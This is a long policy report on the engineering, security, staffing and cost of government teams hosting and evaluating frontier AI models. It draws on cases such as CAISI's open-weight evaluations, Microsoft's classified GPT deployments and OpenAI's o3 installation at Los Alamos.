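Almost all these tools assume an architecture that public software already supports, and would need further work to support an unpublished design. NVIDIA offers free software for fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, and LMSYS released training software for DeepSeek V4 along with its serving engine. Isambard's *LLM Pre-training* tutorial teaches multi-node training to people who have used PyTorch and vLLM, even if they have never used a supercomputer.

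Evaluation software would need the fewest changes. The evaluation framework Inspect exchanges text and tool calls with a server and does not depend on how the model works inside. If the developer's engine accepts requests in a common format, the team can connect it by changing settings. Otherwise, the team has to write a small adaptor and check that tool calls and reasoning text pass through correctly. The sandboxes, logs and scoring programs can stay the same.

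The work needed to collect activations depends on the inference engine. If the team has moved the model to vLLM, it may be able to use vLLM-Lens with small changes. If it runs the developer's engine, it has to find a suitable point in that code to capture them and build something like Goodfire's pipeline. With a JAX model, the engineers would change the function to return the chosen activations as an extra output and then recompile it.

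An unusual design can also make it unclear which values to collect. Most probes are designed for a single residual stream, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passes four parallel streams between layers, and Kimi K3 also stores the outputs of earlier attention layers for later ones to use. A probe on only one stream or stored output may miss information that the model carries in another. The developer of a closed model would have to document this, or researchers would have to find out by experiment.

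Retraining would need the most new code, because every operation in the model must also have a correct backward version. Even with the developer's help, LMSYS's engineers had to adapt the training library Megatron for Kimi K3. Megatron normally passes one array from each group of layers to the next, so they had to pack K3's stored attention outputs into the same array and unpack them in the next group. K3's new attention layers also needed tokens in a different order from the one Megatron uses when it splits a long text among chips. Finally, the engineers had to add a step that sums the gradients of adapters shared by experts on different chips.

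To check this work, LMSYS ran the same tokens through different set-ups and compared every layer's activations and every gradient. A government team could do the same if the developer supplied reference gradients for one or two short training examples, as well as the reference outputs for inference. It would be better to get the developer's own training code and run it on the type of chip it was written for. The team could then start with a small adapter and would need to understand only the parts of the system that its experiment used.

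## How governments have run or reached large models

Governments have used large models in three ways. Some download open weights and serve them on machines they own or rent. Others have the developer or a cloud company install a closed model on a government computer or an isolated network. In the third arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and gives the government access through an API or on the developer's premises. Only the first arrangement leaves all the engineering to the government, and CAISI's reports are the best public record of what that involves.

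### Open weights on rented servers

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese open-weight models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the DeepSeek weights ran locally. Three more evaluations followed over the next ten months.

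| Model | Parameters | Release | CAISI's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 671 billion each | From January 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.04 trillion | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 (finished 8 July) |

CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, and its results for GLM-5.2 after 31 days. The work on GLM-5.2 took 22 of those days, or about 15 working days. In that time CAISI set up the model, checked it, ran nine capability benchmarks and separately tested its safeguards. At that speed, a full evaluation would just fit into the 30-day window in the American executive order. But CAISI started with a working harness and most of the tests, and had already evaluated at least five other Chinese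 models.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. It used Z.ai's recommended settings for text length, token selection and reasoning, and kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation.

CAISI served the eight-bit version instead of the 16-bit one because Z.ai seemed to do the same for its own users. The eight-bit version also fits on one H200 node, while the 16-bit version would need two. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters, so the eight-bit weights take about 753 GB, with roughly 260 GB left on the node for the cache.

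To rule out serving errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published GLM-5.2 scores on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI served on H200s and B200s, it reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score. GLM-5.2's 91.4% and V4 Pro's 90.4% on GPQA-Diamond correspond to whole numbers of questions, 181 and 179 out of 198, so each score probably comes from a single run, which is too little to reveal a fault that lowers the score by 3 points. Neither benchmark requires tools, although CAISI went on to run agent tasks with up to 300 messages each. A replay of recorded tool calls, like Moonshot's test for Kimi hosts, would have checked for tool-calling errors.

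The mathematics tests show how much a host depends on the developer's documentation. Z.ai publishes a prompt that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed format. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower. For a closed model, a prompt like this might exist only in the developer's internal test code, and the host would have to know to ask for it.

CAISI did not do everything that holding the weights allows. It notes that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, but it did not test a version with the refusals removed. Its published results also include no work on activations. The results are good evidence that a government team can serve a model of this size for benchmarks and agent tasks within weeks, but they do not show how long retraining would take.

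The same report compares GLM-5.2 with closed American models, which CAISI ran on the same benchmarks through cloud APIs. Black-box tests therefore don't require a copy of the weights. CAISI served the Chinese models itself, so it didn't have to send its private test questions through the developers' APIs, where Z.ai or DeepSeek could have seen them. CAISI also warns that tests run through those APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

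By contrast, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. A week is much faster than 22 days, but the evaluation was far narrower. The institutes ran only selected hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". One was a benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks, and the other was a simulated company network that the model attacked ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. K3's overall hacking score was based on only one benchmark, so it had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

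The two institutes do not explain which aspect of the hosting caused the problem. Once it could download K3's weights, AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 that it had run on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A team's own server takes longer to set up but then imposes fewer limits on an agent evaluation that uses hundreds of millions of tokens.

Legal and security rules can also stop a government body from running a model that its engineers could handle. According to a checklist from Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, the US Department of Energy does not allow DeepSeek's products, including the open weights, on its systems. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro because it belongs to the Department of Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put its testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose engineers could not practise on the best-documented large model without an exception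 from the department.

Under the checklist, someone also has to review weights as software before running them. The laboratory considers safetensors files low-risk because they hold only arrays. It considers PyTorch's older `.pt` files high-risk because they can contain code that runs when the file opens, and it gives the same rating to options that let a serving engine run extra code from the download. New architectures sometimes depend on such an option until the public engines support them, so a security review would take longest for the models that are already hardest to run.

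### Closed models that a vendor installed

In May 2024, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 on a cloud with no connection to the internet, for use by American intelligence agencies. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the project took 18 months and included an overhaul of an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, who led the project, said his team was unsure how to do it when they started in 2022. The system could answer questions and write code for as many as 10,000 people, but the agencies still had to test and accredit it.

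In January 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure* (2026) reported that GPT-5.2, a much newer model, had reached the company's classified clouds. OpenAI had released it in December 2025, so the rollout to those clouds took at most six and a half weeks.

The two periods are not directly comparable because Microsoft's 18 months began before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Counted from public release, as the GPT-5.2 period is, the GPT-4 installation took almost 14 months, still about nine times as long. The end points may also differ, since the GPT-4 system went live before it was accredited, while Microsoft says only that GPT-5.2 is available.

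Most of the difference probably comes from work Microsoft had to do only once. For GPT-4, it had to prepare the machines, build a network that only the government could reach, and bring in the software the model depends on. It also had to work out how to maintain an AI service that its engineers could not reach over the internet. By 2026 it had done all of this, so adding a model was closer to an update. Microsoft says it sped up the release because of customer demand, so higher priority may also explain part of the difference.

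Each new model requires someone to adapt the serving engine to its architecture, check its output on the isolated machines and carry the files in. Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did this for GPT-5.2, and they would already have done most of it for the public service. Microsoft also lists better monitoring, safety guardrails and support for agents in the classified clouds among its next tasks.

A government that wants to serve closed models itself would start closer to Microsoft's position in 2022 than to its position in 2026. But its first installation should take much less than 18 months if it needs to support only a few evaluators, because Microsoft was building a service for thousands. The steep fall in installation time suggests that a government should set up its machines, network and procedures before it asks for any weights. If it waits until a developer agrees to a handover, this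 one-time work could take up the entire access period.

Other vendor arrangements involve less engineering. Sandia, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, set up a separate copy of ChatGPT inside its own section of Microsoft's cloud so staff could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a web development project, a much smaller job than running a model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million users. Google's air-gapped version of Gemini also leaves operation to the vendor.

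An isolated cloud could suit some evaluations well because it would keep secret test questions away from the developer's ordinary systems, and the government would need no serving team. But these services have offered models only after their public release, too late for pre-release tests. They are also commercial products, so an evaluator might have to negotiate to get safety filters turned off. Nothing in Microsoft's announcement suggests that customers can read activations.

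### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The clearest public case of a developer bringing closed weights to a government's own computer is OpenAI's installation of o3 on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's latest reasoning models would run on Venado for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The weights arrived in May. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (April 2026) describes an OpenAI representative and armed guards bringing o3's weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for national security research.

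Accounts differ on when Venado moved to its classified network. Vox puts the move in August. But on 15 May, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) already described the machine as moving, and the laboratory's August announcement says only that the move happened "earlier this year". The laboratory's statements were made at the time, so they are probably more reliable. Most likely, the move began around May, and the classified use of o3 either started or became public in August. Vox also reports that researchers first used the system for a wide range of science, so o3 may have been running for some time before the weapons work began.

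The announcement of classified use came seven months after the agreement and at most four months after the weights arrived. These periods are upper limits on the engineering time, because they also include contracts, security approval and the move. A team could have had the model answering questions within days of opening the briefcases.

Hardware was not a constraint. Venado has 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor, and 920 chips without a GPU. Vox's figure of 3,480 counts both. Even if each GPU has only 96 GB of fast memory, the smaller of the two sizes NVIDIA sells, the machine could hold well over 100 copies of a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size, and neither partner has said how much of Venado the model uses.

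OpenAI already knew this type of GPU well, which would have avoided most of the porting work. Some may have remained because Venado's CPUs use Arm's design, while most AI servers at the time used x86 processors from Intel or AMD, and programs compiled for one do not run on the other. Venado is also a Cray supercomputer with its own network and scheduling software, so the installers could not copy a setup from OpenAI's data centres unchanged.

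None of the accounts describes how OpenAI and the laboratory divided this work. Los Alamos calls the arrangement a partnership, and OpenAI's staff brought the weights in person, so they probably helped with the installation. Los Alamos also has some of the most experienced supercomputer operators in the world. A regulator would not have the developer's help or such experienced operators unless it arranged for them.

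Scientists got a chat service that they use from their desks, much like the public ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, said demand was immediately overwhelming. The accounts don't mention any study of o3's internals or any retraining. A laboratory that holds the files may be physically able to do both, but its contract or the format of the delivery could prevent it, and neither the contract nor the format is public.

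The installation also disrupted research, because a number of projects lost access to Venado when it moved to the classified network. Los Alamos is replacing the lost capacity with new machines, but these take years. Vox gave summer 2026 as the expected date for Mission, the next machine for national security work, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) gives 2027. A government that plans to borrow an existing supercomputer for evaluations should expect similar conflicts, since it can't easily switch a machine back and forth between sealed and open networks.

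### When the developer keeps the weights

If the developer runs the model, the government needs only a harness and a connection, and has no copy to check against the original. What it can learn depends on how much access the developer gives. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL), which combine what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be enough |
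|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read answers before release. This can include the model's reasoning, a version without refusals, or safety classifiers switched off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also read token probabilities and some activations, change how the software picks tokens, and fine-tune on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as serving settings and internal test methods | A large jump in capability |
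| AL3 | Also read and change all internal states, read gradients, and fine-tune towards any objective | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the design of the agent software | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

AL3 allows nearly all the experiments described in the previous sections, and the weights can stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator could remove refusals, train a probe or steer the model without building a serving engine. But it could not choose when to upgrade the software, and it would lose the model when the access period ends. It also could not be sure that its tests were private unless it could have logging switched off, as the European Commission can.

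Evaluators have usually received much less, mostly black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning. In 2026, CAISI had better black-box access than most. When it tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, their developers had switched off the system-level safeguards, the filters around the model that block certain requests. The refusals trained into the models stayed in place, so the results may still understate what the models can do.

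Evaluators have also had little information. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement has some value, but an evaluator can't use it to find out why two scores differ.

Time is often the tightest limit. Under the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. External evaluators had about a week each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases.

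Handing over weights for a very short period is pointless unless the evaluators can keep the copy. CAISI needed up to 22 days to serve and evaluate an open-weight model with public software. If a developer offers only a week of access, a government should ask for a well-equipped API instead.

To provide the higher levels, a developer's engineers have to get activations out of a fast serving engine, with the same difficulties that Goodfire met, and probably set aside separate machines so that an evaluator's experiments don't disrupt service for paying customers. They know the engine and have the reference outputs, so they should need far less time than an outside team. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison for each evaluation and agree on standard procedures in advance.

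Deeper access can reveal the model's design even if the weights aren't moved. A model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from one list of several thousand activations. The scores therefore follow patterns that reveal the list's length to an evaluator who collects enough complete sets of them. With far more access, a dishonest evaluator might recover parts of the weights. Developers can limit these risks with temporary accounts, audit logs and query caps, or by having evaluators work on site.

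Technical methods might eventually reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor in which two parties can run a joint calculation without seeing each other's data. A government could use one to test a model on secret questions without revealing them or receiving the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that current versions require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such methods must become more efficient before they suit very large calculations. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy-preserving software, so the American government is at least exploring such methods.

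### What guarding closed weights adds

CAISI could put GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers because anyone may download the model. A closed model's weights may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a hostile state, and putting a copy in a government data centre creates one more place to steal them from. Protecting that copy affects nearly every step of the engineering.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the standard reference on how much protection is enough. It defines five security levels according to the attackers that a system can probably stop:

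1. amateurs
2. professionals looking for easy targets
3. criminal groups and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies
5. top-priority operations by those same agencies

A thief will target the least protected copy of the weights, so a developer can reasonably insist that the government's security match its own. This could rule out some of the hardware that is easiest to obtain. The large cloud companies rent out the right chips, but several of them build competing models or own shares in a rival developer.

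At the higher levels, the machines that hold the weights need their own network, which lets very little data out. DeepSeek V4 Pro's files take up 865 GB, and an intruder could copy them in about 12 minutes over an ordinary link of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware lets out only 20 KB per second, copying them would take 16 months. Evaluators could still read every answer at that rate, because 20 KB carries about 5,000 tokens of text, more than an H200 node can generate per second for 64 simultaneous requests even under ideal conditions.

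Researchers could not take activations out of the protected network. Goodfire's compressed activations took 11 KB per token for a single layer, so the narrow link out of the network would carry fewer than two tokens' worth per second. Researchers would have to do their analysis inside the network, which therefore needs its own storage, research software and spare computing power. Agent evaluations also need sandboxes, which may require far more machines than the model does. Putting the sandboxes outside the protected network would force each command and result through the narrow link, while putting them inside would let a possibly dangerous agent run code close to the weights.

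**Offline updates.** An engineer on a connected machine can download a fix for a serving engine bug in minutes, but on an isolated network someone has to download it elsewhere, scan it, get approval and carry it across. If each transfer takes a day, ten fixes take two working weeks, or about half of a 30-day access period. Installation scripts also often download packages without warning, so the first attempt on an isolated network usually fails for a trivial reason. LLNL recommends blocking outgoing internet access even for open-weight models, so a team can get used to these conditions before it receives any closed weights.

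A team can avoid much of the delay by preparing on connected machines. There it can pack the engine, kernels and libraries into one container, to be carried in as a single file, and test the container with random numbers in place of the real weights. The output will be gibberish, but the test exposes memory failures, missing libraries and kernels that don't compile. It won't catch wrong constants or a faulty template, so the team still has to compare outputs with the developer's reference outputs once the weights are in place. The developer would also have to allow its architecture code onto the connected machines, and some developers would refuse.

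The government will want to screen everyone who administers the protected machines, because any of them could probably steal the weights. A security clearance often takes months, and the people who know the developer's engine best may not have one. If they don't, a cleared government engineer has to describe errors to them over the phone, and may not be allowed to send the log. Charnock and colleagues list controls from other industries that would apply here, such as personnel screening, escorts for visitors, separation of duties and giving each person only the access the job requires. Separation of duties is sensible, but it means the person who finds a fault may not be allowed to fix it.

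Evaluators who only read the model's answers don't need the same privileges. If the operators run the server and everyone else uses it through an internal API, only a few people have access to the weights, which keeps the screening and the risk manageable. Scientists use o3 on Venado in a similar way.

### Running a closed model without the developer's engineers

A regulator may one day want to run a closed frontier model entirely on its own because it doubts the developer's claims about the model. None of the cases above is very close to that situation. CAISI served large models without the developers' engineers, but the models' weights and documentation were public, and open-source engines could run them. Los Alamos received closed weights, but as a customer in partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft's government customers use a service that Microsoft operates.

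These cases don't show whether a regulator or an intelligence agency has run a frontier model's weights outside the developer's infrastructure. Both the government and the developer would have good reasons to keep such an arrangement quiet. Even Los Alamos and OpenAI, which publicised their agreement from the start, have not disclosed the division of labour, the number of chips or the terms of use.

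None of the public cases involves a team running an unfamiliar engine with no one to ask for help. CAISI's experience suggests that a small testing centre can handle the serving once the software exists, and the Microsoft and Los Alamos projects suggest that governments can protect a closed model. In a hostile handover, the regulator would lose the help that made each of these cases manageable. It might receive reference outputs it cannot verify and code that works only with the developer's internal systems. If the model is already on sale, the regulator could partly protect itself by recording answers and token probabilities from the developer's public API before the handover. If the model is unreleased, it would do better to have its own engineers watch the original run on the developer's machines and record its outputs there before anyone copies the files.

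## Staff, compute, time and cost before the first experiment

Government institutes publish headcounts, budgets and pay scales, but rarely report how many of their staff keep models running. Job advertisements partly make up for this by describing the work and the skills it requires. These records and the deployments in earlier sections allow a rough estimate of what a team needs between a handover and its first experiment.

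### Staff and budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded, with more than 100 technical staff, £66 million (about $89 million) a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In May 2024, it reported a technical team of just over 30 researchers. The British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

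CAISI has far less. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. NIST, its parent agency, requested $27 million for CAISI in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. By June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the figure at $28 million, with Congress still working on the bill. This money also has to pay for standards, research and briefings.

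The request would add 34 posts. Of the $16 million increase, about $5.1 million is for pay and benefits and $1.8 million is for equipment. Assuming a server with eight B200s costs around $500,000, the equipment money would buy three, but a model with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each needs at least four.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. IFP budgets computing at 8% of staff costs and overheads, or roughly $1.8 million and $5.7 million respectively.

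The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to the parliamentary answer summarised in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office hopes to recruit about 40 more people on contracts in 2027 if the budget allows. The contracts last one year at first, with extensions up to six, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Some of these posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

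FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute with just over 30 staff, is much smaller but still runs its own GPU cluster. It advertised for an *Infrastructure Engineer* to both manage the cluster and support all the institute's technical staff, including those who train frontier open-weight models across several nodes.

### Which staff do the hosting

AISI's Core Technology Team is responsible for this work and also maintains the Inspect harness. AISI's *Software Engineer* advertisement lists "support for a new class of open-weights model on our model hosting platform" as a typical task. Applicants need strong Python, and experience with vLLM and cloud systems is a bonus. The advertisement does not mention writing kernels or moving models between types of chip.

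Other teams need engineers too. In May 2026, AISI (2026) was recruiting for a separate engineering group within its chemical and biological team, to run the platform its researchers share. A security post in Tech Nation's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* covers protecting model weights and isolating GPUs.

Of the 34 posts NIST lists, 12 are jobs that could involve hosting, judging by their titles: research engineers, computer scientists, IT specialists and "members of technical staff". The European Commission is looking for ten technical specialisms, one of which is AI infrastructure, including GPUs, TPUs and other custom chips.

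These institutes are mostly hiring people who can run models that public engines already support. A few of their engineers may also be able to write kernels or port a model from JAX, but a government that expects to need those skills should probably recruit for them separately.

Most AISI salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. A salary of £110,000, near the middle of that range, costs about £128,000 a year with the employer's pension contribution, or $14,000 a month, before payroll taxes and office costs. Most of the technical posts in NIST's request pay $143,913 or $169,279. IFP assumes a higher salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and overheads, which comes to about $29,000 a month. The estimates below therefore use $15,000 to $30,000 per engineer-month, meaning one person's full-time work for a month.

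Security checks on staff can delay the first experiment. AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advertisement requires a level of security clearance, and applicants for that level should normally have lived in Britain for five years. The people who look after a closed model's weights would probably need at least as much vetting.

### Building machines or renting them

Isambard-AI shows how long a government may wait if it has to build its own computer. When work began in late 2023, Bristol had no data centre or operations team for the machine, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. The early dates below come from *Isambard-AI* by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, and the last two from the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*.

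| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The government asks supercomputer centres whether they could host a large AI system within 12 months |
| September 2023 | Bristol wins the project |
| October 2023 | The university awards the contract to HPE |
| December 2023 | Builders start on the concrete base |
| 11 March 2024 | A modular data centre arrives by truck, in parts |
| 26 March 2024 | The first 168 GPUs power up and repeat their factory tests |
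| Late 2024 | Early users run pilot projects |
| August 2025 | The full system of 5,448 GPUs opens to users |

The first 168 GPUs, which would have been enough for any of the estimates below, were running only about five months after the contract. The team had an advantage, since it was already building another supercomputer on the same site. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected early users in May or June 2024 and the full system by the end of that year, but both came at least several months late. Assembling those first GPUs was evidently not the slow part.

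Isambard-AI cost over £200 million to build, and over £300 million with five or six years of running costs. That would come to £1.05 to £1.26 ($1.40 to $1.70) per GPU-hour used if every GPU ran around the clock, or $7 to $8.50 if the GPUs were busy a fifth of the time. A team that evaluates a few models a year would therefore save little by owning machines, although it may have to own them for security.

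Rental prices depend on the supplier, the length of the contract and how scarce the chips are that month. The ranges below are round planning assumptions, which a team should replace with the prices it is offered. The rack-scale systems are NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, which each connect 72 GPUs.

| | Assumed price per GPU-hour | Unit | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $3–8 | 8 GPUs | $17,000–46,000 |
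| B200 | $5–12 | 8 GPUs | $29,000–69,000 |
| Rack-scale system | $6–15 | 72 GPUs | $311,000–778,000 |

Public computers can be a cheaper source of GPU time. British researchers can apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours through a first-time grant and up to a million for national projects. The University of Bristol's portal creates the accounts and storage for an approved project in seconds. However, a developer may not allow closed weights on a machine with thousands of users.

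### Estimates for three handovers

The figures in this part are original estimates, not any institute's. They cover the time from receiving the files to having a copy that the team has checked and connected to its test software. They assume the following:

- The team has already hired and vetted its staff, and has a working evaluation harness and sandboxes.
- The open-weight model has 1.6 trillion parameters, like DeepSeek V4 Pro. The closed models have 5 trillion, which is purely illustrative.
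- An engineer-month costs $15,000 to $30,000, and GPUs cost what the table above assumes. The low figure for the open-weight model uses H200s, and all the others use B200s.
- The team rents the GPUs day and night for the whole period. For the undocumented model, it rents eight for the first three-quarters of the time and the full number for the rest.
- The costs leave out secure buildings, sandbox servers, AI agents' fees and the developer's own staff.

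| | Open-weight model that public engines support | Closed GPU model, with serving code and some developer help | Closed TPU or Trainium model, as weights with little documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8–16 | 16–64 | 8, then 32–128 |
| Serving and kernels, engineer-months | 0.25–1 | 1–6 | 6–24 |
| Porting the model code | 0 | 0 | 6–24 |
| Platform and network | 0.1–0.5 | 0.5–3 | 2–6 |
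| Security | 0 | 0.5–3 | 1–4 |
| Evaluation software and checks | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–1.5 | 1–3 |
| Total engineer-months | 0.6–2 | 2.5–13.5 | 16–61 |
| People at any one time | About 3 | 4–5 | 5–6 |
| Calendar time | 1–3 weeks | 3–12 weeks | 3–12 months |
| GPU-hours | 1,300–8,100 | 8,100–129,000 | 30,000–328,000 |
| Staff cost | $9,000–60,000 | $38,000–405,000 | $240,000–1.8 million |
| GPU cost | $4,000–97,000 | $40,000–1.5 million | $150,000–3.9 million |
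| Total cost | $13,000–160,000 | $80,000–2 million | $0.4–5.8 million |
| Main risk | An unnoticed error in the template or settings | Code that depends on the developer's internal systems | No way to show that the copy is faithful |

The estimate for the supported open-weight model has the best evidence behind it. Umans took about a week with Kimi K3, and CAISI took 22 days with GLM-5.2, including the evaluation. Three weeks is therefore generous for a team that has done this before, though a newcomer might need it.

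The closest cases to the closed GPU model are Microsoft's installation of GPT-5.2, which took at most six and a half weeks, and OpenAI's installation of o3 at Los Alamos, which took at most four months. Both had the developer's cooperation and experienced operators. The three-week low estimate assumes that the developer's engine starts on the government's machines with few changes. The accelerator counts are the minimums for a model with 5 trillion parameters stored at half a byte to two bytes each.

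The estimate for the undocumented TPU or Trainium model, 16 to 61 engineer-months (1.3 to 5 person-years), is the weakest because no public case resembles it. The best guide is the tuning of DeepSeek V4, which took at least one or two person-years. That was a larger job than a single port, but the engineers had full documentation and a working reference. Renting TPUs would save little of this work, because the team would still have no code to run on them. If the team cannot work out the order of operations from the files, the port might fail.

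At the high end, the GPUs cost more than the people in all three cases, mostly because they sit idle while engineers look for faults. A team can avoid much of this cost by debugging on one node with a few layers of the model and renting the other nodes only for full tests. The savings would be largest for the closed GPU model, where 64 B200s for 12 weeks account for $1.5 million of the $2 million total.

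### How many GPU-hours an evaluation takes

Getting a model to run may take fewer GPU-hours than testing it properly. For example, one CAISI benchmark has 285 difficult hacking tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable program. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro up to 1 million weighted tokens per task, ran it on only some of the tasks, and estimated the full score statistically.

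Weighted tokens count some kinds of token more heavily than others, so the budget does not correspond to a fixed amount of output. The upper limit for one pass is 285 million tokens, if the model used the whole budget for output on every task.

The conversion to GPU-hours depends on speed:

*GPU-hours = output tokens ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)*

Two speeds from earlier sections give a plausible range of about 25 to 226 tokens per second per GPU. Umans got the lower figure with Kimi K3 on 16 B200s, which produced about 400 tokens per second in total. LMSYS got the higher figure on GB300s with an older DeepSeek model and long prompts.

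| | Output tokens | GPU-hours at 25 tokens/s per GPU | GPU-hours at 226 tokens/s per GPU | Cost at $5–12 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 285 million | 3,170 | 350 | $1,800–38,000 |
| Ten passes | 2.85 billion | 31,700 | 3,500 | $18,000–380,000 |

On 16 GPUs, one pass would take between 22 hours and eight days, and ten passes would take between nine days and 12 weeks. Ten passes are reasonable because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single pass is weak evidence of its reliability.

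DeepSeek's own API charged $3.48 per million output tokens, so the output from one pass would have cost under $1,000. Hosting the model costs more because a government's machines serve a few dozen agents at a time, while DeepSeek's serve thousands of users. In return, the government keeps its tests private and controls the model.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that agents' measured ability rises when evaluators let them use more tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million total tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The effect was larger on AISI's own hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take a human about 14 hours.

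About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

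AISI's runs, at 50 million tokens per task, cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60. That is too little to pay for 50 million new tokens at the prices of most frontier models. Some runs may have ended early, and most of the tokens were probably earlier text, reread at a lower price from a prefix cache.

The same distinction matters on a team's own machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) replaces earlier parts of a transcript with a summary once it exceeds 130,000 tokens, so 100,000 is a reasonable average length. At that length, a total of 50 million tokens would allow 500 steps. If the model writes 500 tokens at each step and its tools return another 500, the model writes only 250,000 tokens in a run. At the slower speed, all 285 tasks would take about 840 GPU-hours with prefix caching and nearly 10,000 without it.

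Anyone planning an evaluation therefore needs to know how it counts tokens. Under these assumptions, a budget of 50 million total tokens could take less computing than one of 1 million weighted tokens, but raising CAISI's weighted budget tenfold could make one pass take as much computing as ten passes at the original budget.

Evaluators can save some compute by repeating each test only until the estimate is precise enough. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that does this.

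### What fits into 30 days

Suppose a government has a model for 30 days, the period set out in the American executive order, and must then return it. The table's calculations are for running CAISI's 285 tasks on 16 GPUs for the open-weight model and 64 for the closed ones. They use the same assumed speeds per GPU for all three models, although a 5-trillion-parameter model might well be slower.

| | Days left after set-up | One pass | Ten passes |
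|---|---|---|---|
| Supported open-weight model | 9–23 | Fits | Fits only at the faster speed |
| Closed GPU model with code and help | 9 at best | Fits if set-up takes about four weeks or less | Fits only with a quick set-up and the faster speed |
| Undocumented TPU or Trainium model | None | Does not fit | Does not fit |

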